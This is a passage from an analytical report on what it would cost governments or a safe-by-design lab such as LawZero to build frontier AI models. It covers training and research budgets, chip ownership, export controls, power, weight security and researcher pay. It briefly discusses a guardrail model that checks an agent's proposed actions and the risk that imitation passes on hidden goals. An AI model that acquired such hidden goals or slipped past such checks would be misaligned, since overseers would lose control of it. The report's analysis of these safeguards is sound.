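These totals are rough. Each share covers every model a company released in the period, so a laboratory that trained only one model a year might have a different ratio. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares.

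Even so, a research programme costing $1 billion to $2 billion helps explain why Schwarz of Thomson Reuters and Bengio put the cost of a competitive model at a billion dollars or more. Their figures are reasonable if the developer has to work out how to do a training run as well as pay for it, though they seem high for a single run alone.

A follower should be able to skip some of that work, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas succeed. MiniMax's higher share fits this theory. Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude as training material. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because there are only three companies to compare.

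The leading laboratories have since moved to much larger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with about $4.1 billion going to computing for research and training, $2.7 billion to running models for customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. By these figures, a $190 million run would have been less than 5% of Anthropic's research and training computing that year. The figures come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, so they may be somewhat off, but only an enormous error would make such a run a large share of that spending.

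A government that budgets only for the final training run will therefore cover only the cheapest part of the work. It could still succeed if someone else had published a complete recipe, including the data and the failures to avoid, but frontier developers rarely do.

### Renting computers or building data centres

A developer can rent chips by the hour, or buy them and build the data centers and power supply to run them. Renting avoids a large upfront payment but becomes very expensive at the scale of a frontier laboratory. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to use one cluster of chips, according to Leicht.

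His own plan is to buy about three million chips of the B200's generation, which he expects to cost $275–300 billion including the data centres to house them, or $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. If every chip ran around the clock for four years, they would cost between $2.60 and $2.90 per chip-hour, less than a third of the rental price in late November. If construction delays halved the hours of use, the cost would still be less than $6 per chip-hour. Electricity and maintenance would add to this, but buying looks cheaper than renting as long as the project can keep the chips busy.

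A government that buys chips also takes on the risk that the project fails. If that happens after a year, it may have to sell or lease its data centre at a loss, whereas a government that rented chips can stop paying when the contract ends. Even the leading companies may be unable to raise enough money on their own for the projects they are planning, which cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

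Much of a commercial laboratory's computing capacity serves customers, and a national project could do without some of it. A ministry with 10,000 users needs far less inference than ChatGPT, so OpenAI's or Anthropic's spending is an imperfect guide to what a country would need to spend. But a model with very few users also earns very little revenue, so taxpayers would have to cover more of the research bill.

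### Last year's model gets cheaper and the frontier gets more expensive

Leading developers keep spending more on each generation of models, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, based on a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues. Anthropic's total spending on computing has recently grown even faster, by a factor of about four a year, compared with three at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

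That total includes serving customers, so it does not measure the cost of training. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the final run for any one of those models would have cost a small part of one quarter's spending. The total budget has probably grown much faster than the cost of a typical run.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer a year from now would need a sixth of the operations to reach today's level of ability.

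Some of this progress comes after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Yet their scores on the company's internal index of ability rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic improved the later models through reinforcement learning, which also costs money but does not require a new pretraining run.

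Suppose a frontier run costs $200 million today, and a government sets aside $200 million for one run in each of the next two years. The table assumes that chip prices stay the same, algorithms improve sixfold a year and the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

| | Today | One year on | Two years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching today's best model | $200 million | $33 million | $6 million |
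| Cost of matching the best model of the time | $200 million | $400–700 million | $800 million–$2.5 billion |
| Share of a frontier run that $200 million buys | 100% | 29–50% | 8–25% |

The government's model would still improve every year, because it would benefit from better algorithms too. The table's last row makes the lag look worse than it is. Let g be the yearly growth in spending on a frontier run. The leaders' effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of 6g a year, while the government's grows by 6. After one year, the government reaches a level that the leaders passed some months before. The gap grows each year by

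12 × ln g ÷ ln(6g) months

For g between 2 and 3.5, this is three to five months. After two years of fixed spending, the government would be seven to ten months behind. A model that far behind might be acceptable for a tax office but useless for a cyber defence agency.

This result assumes that the government's laboratory gets every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leaders do. If secrecy limited the laboratory to a threefold gain a year, it would fall behind by seven to eight months each year instead. A laboratory can get some of the benefit of these improvements through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut computing needs several-fold but probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which the owner can refuse.

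The sixfold average may also hide large differences between small and large runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms save little computing power in small models and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If real algorithms behave like this, a country with a small budget would benefit less from new algorithms than one with a large budget, and an experiment on a small model could make a good idea look worthless.

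### An $8 million model and a $500 billion project

The low end of the published range comes from *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), in which Sandra Malagon and colleagues examined what Brazil and Mexico could afford. They estimated the cost of training a model on ten trillion tokens over either 90 or 150 days. The total was $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with older A100s, because a project needs more of the older chips and more electricity. They argue that a country with few chips can compensate by training for longer, and that the resulting model would be usable and open to inspection, though it would not compete at the frontier.

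These sums are plausible for a single training run. At $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, $8–14 million would rent enough H100 time for about 4 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ to train R1, the model that alarmed investors in American AI companies in early 2025. DeepSeek also paid for the research that made R1 possible, which a team in Brasília or Mexico City could not do with $10 million. But the team could use what DeepSeek and others have published, and this may be enough to build a model for a public service in Portuguese or Spanish.

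At the other end, Leicht asks what it would cost a group of middle powers to build a laboratory that could match the American leaders within about two years and stay level with them. He thinks the widely quoted prices of Chinese training runs mislead governments, because a laboratory also needs computing power for experiments, for reinforcement learning at scale and for the AI agents that would write much of its code. His budget covers four years:

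| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win and keep political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies, such as parts of Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents during the first 18 months | $3 billion |
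| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The items add up to about $500 billion, more than half of it for chips and data centres. The second-largest item would pay for cheaper electricity for industry, compensation for regions that host data centres and similar measures unrelated to training a model. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes", though he notes that some governments were considering such spending anyway. Without these political payments and the company purchases, the project would cost $381–406 billion.

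He writes that he is not an expert on chips or data centres and that "my numbers might be off by a lot", although he feels reasonably confident of the order of magnitude. He assumes that the project would need about as much computing power as one major American laboratory had scheduled, and he expects those laboratories to add more. He also says that readers may take the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan is absurd, and he doubts that any government will carry it out.

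At least one item looks too low: the $3 billion for running costs within the $13 billion energy budget. The data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a year at full power would cost nearly $3 billion, so the allowance would not cover four years unless most of the chips arrived late. The shortfall hardly affects the total, since even four years at full power would add less than $10 billion.

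The size of the largest item, computing, matters much more. Including the temporary rentals, it would cost $300–325 billion, or about $75–80 billion a year. Anthropic was already spending nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept quadrupling each year, it would overtake the coalition's average in about six months. Growth that fast cannot last indefinitely, and part of Anthropic's spending serves customers. But the comparison suggests that even $500 billion might not keep a project at the frontier for four years.

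A project that rented its computers might cost less. Suppose it spent $0.8–2 billion in its first year, the range that the three companies' research ratios imply for a $190 million run. If spending doubled each year, the four-year total would be $12–30 billion. If it grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, the total would be roughly $50–120 billion. These sums exclude staff and assume that one large run a year is enough. They also assume that the project can rent all the computing it needs, which a government worried about an American cut-off might not want to rely on. Most of the remaining difference from the $500 billion plan is the price of owning capacity on the scale of an American laboratory.

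The $8 million for the model and the $500 billion for the project are therefore both defensible estimates, but for different purposes. Brazil could use the $8 million model to teach students and process public documents, but not to replace Mythos 5 in defending its banks from hackers. A country that wants to build a frontier model only once, to prove that it can, would pay something in between.

### Would a safe-by-design objective cost more?

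Leicht's budget assumes the conventional method. No one has published a cost estimate for training a frontier model with the Scientist AI objective, but Bengio expects the computing cost to be similar. Whether he is right depends largely on how many explanations the system has to generate and evaluate.

Training on the Explainer's output as well as ordinary text could roughly double the cost of a run or more. If the Explainer wrote one token of explanation for every token of ordinary text, developers would train the model on twice as many tokens. Per weight, training usually takes six operations for each token and generating text takes two. The total for each original token would therefore rise from 6 operations to 14 (12 for training and 2 for generation), or 2.3 times as many, and a $190 million run would cost about $440 million. If generation reached only 10% utilisation, compared with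 40% for training, the cost would be about $630 million.

With only one token of explanation for every ten tokens of text, the increase would be 13% to 23%, depending on utilisation. That is smaller than the difference between two advertised prices for renting a chip. LawZero could use small models to measure how much explanation is needed, but it would have to check that larger models did not need more.

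Conventional developers already pay for artificial text and reinforcement learning. Scientist AI might also save money if it could do without most of the reinforcement learning, which is one of the least efficient uses of chips. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning accounted for a fifth of the operations and half the cost. But LawZero has yet to show that it can train a competitive agent from the Predictor without an equally expensive stage.

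The research programme is more likely than the final training run to make a safe-by-design model expensive. A conventional follower can hire people who already know the standard method. Nobody has yet trained a large model with LawZero's objective, so its researchers would have to find out which data labels, network sizes and training schedules work. For a $190 million run, the difference between MiniMax's ratio and OpenAI's amounts to more than $1 billion, and a new method could easily need more experiments than OpenAI needed in 2024.

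LawZero's mathematical guarantee also rules out the most effective way to save money, which is to start from an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. Distillation is harder too. Scientist AI could treat another model's answers as a record of what that model produced, but if it learned to imitate them, it might acquire the hidden goals that the design is meant to avoid.

Bengio accepted that a separate guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the cost of training, which is why he prefers to use a single network for both. Even with a single network, each check takes another run of the model. If a hospital's agent proposed a million actions a day and the guardrail read 2,000 tokens to judge each one, a model with 100 billion active weights would need 4 × 10²⁰ operations a day. That would take about 1,100 chip-hours on H100s at 10% utilisation, or $3,000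 a day. A hospital could afford this for actions that might destroy patient records, but might not want to pay for a check every time the agent opened a file.

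## Chips, data centres and power

A country with enough money for a frontier model still needs advanced chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. The United States can refuse to sell it the chips, and a congested power grid can delay the data centres for years.

### Who has the computing power

About 72% of the AI computing power the world has acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The October 2026 estimate uses customs records. Because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, these records show where the chips go next, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

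Many policy papers still use older figures. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the United States about 75% of AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These shares come from an Epoch AI dataset of known chip clusters, which covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, also puts Europe at roughly 5%, based on its own list of European data centres.

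| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) |
| Computing power acquired since 2022, from customs records, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Not given |
| Electrical capacity of AI data centres, 2026 | Not given | About 11% | About 5% |

China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may come mostly from the change of method. Its share is about 18% by number of chips in the customs data, but Europe 2031 puts it at 5% in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. Chinese chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work.

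Much of the computing power outside the United States also belongs to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. A data centre near Frankfurt may therefore belong to a company that must obey orders from the US government. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that a government does not necessarily control a plant on its territory, or even a company with its headquarters there. A country that fears the United States could cut off its access to computing power has to check who owns the chips it uses as well as where they are.

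### What middle powers own

The public machines are small by commercial standards, and the largest European project is still on paper.

| Machine or programme | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | About 5,400 | In operation |
| Jupiter, Germany | About 24,000 | In operation |
| Alice Recoque, France | Not given | Planned for 2026 |
| Five EU gigafactories | More than 100,000 each | Planned for 2027, but no construction by June 2026 |
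| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | A C$2 billion budget, not a single machine | Announced in December 2024 |

Isambard-AI and Jupiter together have about 29,000 chips of the H100's generation, less than 0.2% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts worldwide.

The gigafactories would add at least half a million chips, but the 2027 date looks unrealistic. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest from possible builders. A year later, nobody had started building a gigafactory, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. By contrast, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December.

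Canada's strategy includes up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. The full amount would buy about 7,000 B200 chips at Leicht's estimate of $92,000 to $100,000 for each chip and its share of a data centre. Private companies have announced far larger Canadian sites, including one of 2.4 gigawatts and one of 1.2 gigawatts, but they may not build them, and the government may not be able to use them if they do.

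### How long a training run takes

Dividing the chip-hours in the cost formula by the number of chips gives the length of a run. At 40% utilisation, all of Isambard-AI's chips would do about 1.9 × 10²³ useful operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 530 days. The table compares this with larger machines, assuming that the gigafactory would use the faster B200s.

| | Chips | 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
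|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 530 days | 4.4 years |
| Jupiter | 24,000 | 120 days | 1 year |
| One EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 13 days | 38 days |
| Leicht's plan for middle powers | 3 million | 10 hours | 30 hours |

In practice, training a model would take longer than ten hours, because each step needs the result of the one before and chips in several countries would spend much of their time waiting for one another. But the ten-hour figure shows that Leicht sized his plan for more than one run. Over four years, three million chips could provide enough computing power for about 3,500 runs of 10²⁶ operations each, or about 350 if each final run and its experiments together needed ten times as much as the run alone.

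Leicht wants to use most of the capacity for research and AI agents, and later for customers. The capacity would also allow much larger models. A training run of 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the size of the one in the example, would take the three million chips about six weeks.

A government could train a single model of 10²⁶ operations on Jupiter in four months if it locked out every other user. If it also ran experiments like those Epoch AI found at three developers, the work would take between one and a half and three and a half years, and the model would no longer be at the frontier when it was finished.

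LawZero's planned experiments are much easier to accommodate. Isambard-AI could train a model with ten billion weights on ten trillion tokens in little more than three days. If the Scientist AI objective needed twice the computing power, training would take about a week. Canada and Germany can therefore test whether the method works at small scale without waiting for a new data centre.

Europe as a whole may already have enough chips for frontier training. If it has 5% of Stanford's total, that is about 850,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10²⁶ operations in less than four days. That estimate may be too high, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Most of Europe's chips are also already doing other work for their owners, so a government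 would have to rent them or take them over.

### Who can refuse to sell the chips

An AI chip depends on several near-monopolies. Nvidia and its competitors design their chips with software that comes mostly from three companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the designs onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The shares in the table come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

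| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | United States |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC | 92% made in Taiwan | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 100% between them | South Korea (first two), United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | Chinese refiners | 99% | China |

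The 92% figure comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, so Taiwan's share may now be lower. It is still high enough that a Chinese blockade of the island could stop a national AI project, even one the US government supported.

The United States could most simply cut off a coalition's supply of chips by forbidding Nvidia to sell to it. Buying from another designer would not help much, because the largest alternatives are Google and Amazon, which are also American. The coalition could design its own chip, but the United States also controls exports of design software and manufacturing equipment. Its rules can cover chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology, so TSMC might need American permission to make a European design.

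The United States has used these powers against China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further and sorted all countries into three tiers, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The plan gave eighteen close allies, including Canada and Germany, preferential access to chips. It gave countries under arms embargoes almost none, and capped the computing power the rest could import. Some EU members were in the capped group, so a joint European project would have had partners under different rules. The Trump administration rescinded the plan in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, but kept the legal authority behind it, which it used for its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

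Leicht finds it hard to imagine an administration that restricts frontier models but lets an allied project buy unlimited chips to build its own. He sees Nvidia as the project's best protection, because the company wants many customers and has far more influence in Washington than Anthropic. American officials might also not take the project seriously enough to stop it. The project would be less protected if it began to succeed and intelligence agencies became concerned, or if Nvidia had too few chips for all its best customers.

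A ban on chip sales would take effect more slowly than a ban on model access, because a country can keep using the chips it already has. But it could not buy the next generation, while its competitors could. A government worried about this should take delivery early, before the project looks threatening, though it would then own more chips of an older type.

China cannot fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A public project run by American allies could hardly depend on chips smuggled past export controls, although Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

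### Europe's and East Asia's own chokepoints

The United States also depends on foreign suppliers. Leicht proposes that if it refused to sell chips to a middle-power project, the coalition should restrict exports of ASML's EUV machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. He calls this a "coercion shield".

The threat is partly aimed at Nvidia, which would lose its supplies and so have a reason to lobby for the coalition. Leicht also points out that the United States would only have to keep selling a product that an American company wants to sell. If it expected the project to fail anyway, it might prefer selling to a fight over its own supplies.

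A weakness of the plan is that a ban on new EUV machines would mainly reduce chip production in later years, because the machines ASML has already delivered would keep printing chips. ASML could do damage sooner by refusing to maintain the installed machines. However, most of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, and Nvidia's chips come from the same Taiwanese factories that would supply the coalition, so refusing maintenance would cut off Europe's chips as well as America's.

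*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cautions more generally that controlling one bottleneck does not end dependence on others. South Korea's memory makers need imported machines and chemicals. ASML makes key parts of its EUV light source in California, so the United States could retaliate against the company the coalition was using as leverage.

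The coalition would also need its members to join and stay. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, since they depend on American security guarantees. Without South Korea, the coalition would have no leverage over the supply of memory chips. Even with South Korea, the United States would still have Micron, its own memory manufacturer. Washington could also offer the Netherlands a private deal, and Dutch voters might question why their most valuable company should suffer for a laboratory in another country.

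China's experience with gallium suggests that such a threat is hard to make work. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, but the American share of new AI computing power kept growing. Akimitsu explains that a higher price for such a material hardly changes the cost of the final product, so a supplier has power only if the buyer runs out. An EUV embargo would be harder to get around, because no other company makes the machines, but it would still have to last long enough to cause a shortage.

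The shield is therefore more useful for deterrence than for retaliation. It could make an American official hesitate before banning sales, but if the United States imposed a ban anyway, the coalition would probably run out of chips first. Leicht himself calls it "a highly risky bet", because it would use up leverage that middle powers could otherwise use to secure guaranteed access to American models.

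### Power and building time

The 5 to 6 gigawatts in Leicht's plan equal the output of five or six typical nuclear power plants and exceed London's average electricity use. Europe 2031 projects that all of Europe's AI data centres will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so the plan would require a further two and a half to three times that amount.

That much power should be available eventually. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of European capacity by 2031, more than a third of it in France, assuming companies build most of what they have announced. Leicht would spread his data centres across places with spare power, such as Scandinavia, France, Spain and Australia.

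Getting connected takes longer than finding the power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a large data centre takes from final approval to its first running chips:

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| Britain | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

At these speeds, a site approved in January 2027 would start running in January 2029 in the United States and in July 2030 in Germany. These times exclude planning and permits, and reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. These are rough averages for each country, and individual projects can be much faster. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its Texas site running in 13 months.

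Most of the delay comes from the grid. Operators wait for permission to connect and for large transformers, which take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes up to five. Some install gas turbines on site to start sooner. For a commercial 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs $543 million over its lifetime, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled. A government laboratory with few customers would lose less revenue, but the delay would still put it further behind the frontier.

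Cheap electricity or a tax break is therefore a poor substitute for a quick connection. Governments can build infrastructure faster when they think it matters enough. Leicht cites Germany, which built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But every household could feel that crisis, and a plan to catch up with American AI companies might not get the same support.

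Power is a much smaller problem for a project that needs only one training run. About 10,000 B200s could do 10²⁶ operations in four months. Leicht's ratios imply that they would need about 20 megawatts and cost about $1 billion, including their share of a data centre. Many existing sites could supply that much power.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole project without paying for the training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the thief could send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the data centre limited all outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, and the security team would have a better chance of noticing it.

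Such a limit would not stop an employee with a hard drive or a spy who had tampered with the equipment. A project that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services also needs to encrypt the weights, keep them on isolated computers, vet its staff and restrict how many people can access the files. These measures cost money and slow down research. They would be especially awkward for a multinational project, because its data centres and employees would be spread across several countries and a lapse by the least careful partner could expose the weights they all share.

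Leicht's budget allows for "somewhat secure" data centres but gives no separate figure for security. If serious protection added 5% to 10% (a hypothetical range) to his $275–300 billion for chips and buildings, it would cost $14–30 billion. Security could take a larger share of a small laboratory's budget, because some costs hardly depend on the size of the model. A hundred security staff at C$250,000 each would cost C$25 million a year. If LawZero spent its C$300 million evenly over three years, those staff would take up a quarter of its annual budget.

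Data centre buildings also need protection. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction was fastest. One estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times the price before the fighting.

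Safe-by-design training does not remove the need for this protection, because a thief could fine-tune a stolen model towards a different objective. Theft would also destroy much of the bargaining power a country hoped to gain from owning the model. LawZero could avoid most of the security expense for its small research models by publishing their weights, if the models were too weak to be dangerous. A state that built a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would have to pay for security from the start, because it could not undo a theft of the weights.

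## Researchers, pay and AI agents

A competitor can get much of the knowledge behind a laboratory's model without stealing its weights, by hiring the people who trained it. A national project would depend on such hiring, and so would a full-scale Scientist AI, because Bengio wants to build it with most of the tools behind today's leading models.

### Know-how that moves with staff

Leicht thinks a frontier project needs a few exceptional leaders and a much larger group of engineers, most of them from leading laboratories. The leaders need what he calls research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. The engineers need to have worked on a large training run.

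Someone who has worked on such a run might know unpublished details, such as which mixtures of training text made the model worse or how to restart after hundreds of chips fail. If experienced staff let a newcomer skip half the experiments behind a $190 million run, the newcomer would save roughly $0.3–0.9 billion, based on Epoch AI's research ratios.

Leicht calls this kind of hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The law generally lets people use the skills they learned in an old job, but not take confidential files with them. Leicht observes that researchers move between the American laboratories so often that no secret lasts long, and a new project could benefit from the same movement.

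Leicht also expects the opportunity to shrink, because laboratories are increasingly dividing knowledge among their teams. A rival can hire one engineer who understands a whole training method, but if five teams each know one part, it has to recruit from all five. AI agents add to the problem, since staff who get answers from an internal agent have less need to share what they know with colleagues. He offers no measurements of how fast this is happening, but if he is right, a country that waits five years to start hiring will get less for its money.

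### A staff bill of about $65 billion

Leicht budgets about $65 billion for staff over four years, out of a total of roughly $500 billion. He offers the figures as speculation, to show the order of magnitude. The last column divides each sum by the number of people.

| Item | People | Cost over four years | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million a year |
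| Senior researchers | About 150 | $10 billion | $17 million a year |
| Technical staff | About 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million a year |
| Compensation for shares that recruits give up | All of the above | At least $10 billion | $3.2 million, paid once |
| **Total** | **About 3,160** | **$62.5 billion** | |

The $10 billion figure for senior researchers does not match his description. He would pay them $5–8 million a year each, which comes to $3–4.8 billion over four years. He does not explain the remaining $5.2–7 billion.

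The largest item can be checked against Anthropic's accounts. The company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), which is about $1.3 million a year. At that rate, 3,000 people would cost a little over $15 billion over four years, well under half of Leicht's $40 billion. Anthropic's average includes sales and office staff, so its engineers probably cost more than that.

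Leicht's main reason for the higher figure is that his project would have no shares to offer and would have to pay in cash. At Anthropic's November listing price of $83 a share, its employees' options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The company does not disclose how it divided the awards, so the average gives little indication of what any one person holds. But somebody with even a tenth of the average would hesitate to leave for a salary of $3.3 million.

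The $10 billion that Leicht proposed in June for forfeited shares, before the listing, now looks too low. About $85 billion of Anthropic's total consists of stock units that employees receive only if they stay long enough, an average of $16 million per employee. At that average, $10 billion would compensate about 620 Anthropic employees, a fifth of the people he wants to hire. A project could limit the cost by recruiting from companies whose shares have risen less, or by hiring people who joined recently and would forfeit little.

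Founders of existing AI companies would be the hardest to tempt with money. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) reported in May, his stake was worth about $19 billion, more than 50 times what Leicht proposes to pay each founder of the new laboratory. The coalition would therefore have to look one level down, for people who could lead a laboratory but do not have such a large stake in one.

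High pay does not guarantee that researchers stay. Kabir mentions one who left Meta in September after a year, although the company had reportedly recruited them with a package worth more than $1 billion.

Leicht's numbers have errors in both directions, but $65 billion is a reasonable guess at the cost of hiring most of a leading laboratory's technical staff for cash. A smaller project might not need that many people. Around 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Paying 300 people Leicht's figure of $3.3 million a year would cost about $1 billion a year. Cohere had almost as many employees as Anthropic at the time, 275, but had raised $435 million, compared with Anthropic's $7 billion. A few hundred good people were evidently enough to build a leading model if they also had the money for computers.

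### Can a safety mission replace pay?

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that it could grow to 100 within a year and to well over 300 later. LawZero cannot pay what Anthropic pays. Employing 100 people at Anthropic's average cost per employee would use up Canada and Germany's C$300 million in about 20 months, leaving nothing for chips.

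A safe-by-design project can offer researchers a respected leader and a cause. Leicht thinks these matter a great deal, because researchers judge a project by its leaders' taste and by how freely those leaders can act on it. Bengio is the most cited living scientist, and many people in the industry learned from him or from his work.

On 8 October Bengio appealed directly to people working at frontier AI companies. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company, or the United States, must reach self-improving AI first because it alone would use the technology responsibly. He writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders and has a plan to secure billions more in funding,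 but lacks time and people.

Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees see far more information than the public and have more resources to change things. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building, but stay because they fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

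This objection is stronger for some jobs than for others. A safety researcher who can delay a release or fix a flaw in Anthropic's next model may do more good there than at LawZero. An engineer who mostly makes training faster has less reason to think that staying makes the company safer, and a new laboratory needs such engineers most.

The known departures give LawZero only modest encouragement:

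- Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the evaluator METR. He wants outsiders to be able to see what happens inside the companies, which he thinks is a condition for slowing them down.
- Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and decided to leave the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).
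- Evan Hubinger, who had managed Benton at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. He remained at the company.

Benton and Coxon left Anthropic less than three months before its listing, and anyone who left then gave up unvested shares. So some people will sacrifice money for their beliefs. But neither joined a rival developer, whether safe by design or not. Both also left before LawZero's large grant and Bengio's appeal, so their choices are poor evidence of who LawZero can attract now.

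Hubinger's position may be the more common one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Coxon attributed such behaviour to a kind of fatalism, in which people accept that the race will happen and try to make their own part of it safe. Another open letter is unlikely to persuade people to leave if they already share Bengio's fears and have stayed. They might leave for an employer that could plausibly change the outcome, which is a reason for LawZero to publish experimental results soon.

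A safety mission would be less useful to a project like Leicht's. Benton says that holding progress at today's pace could be "a win", and someone with that view would be unlikely to join a new laboratory meant to catch up with OpenAI. The coalition could appeal to patriotism instead, and Leicht believes that many people from middle powers who work in American laboratories would be open to that appeal. But people drawn by one appeal may dislike the other, and a safe-by-design national frontier model would need both groups.

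If Anthropic lists its shares, its staff might become easier to hire away, because someone who has sold $10 million of shares can afford to work for LawZero at a professor's salary.

### Research chairs and visas

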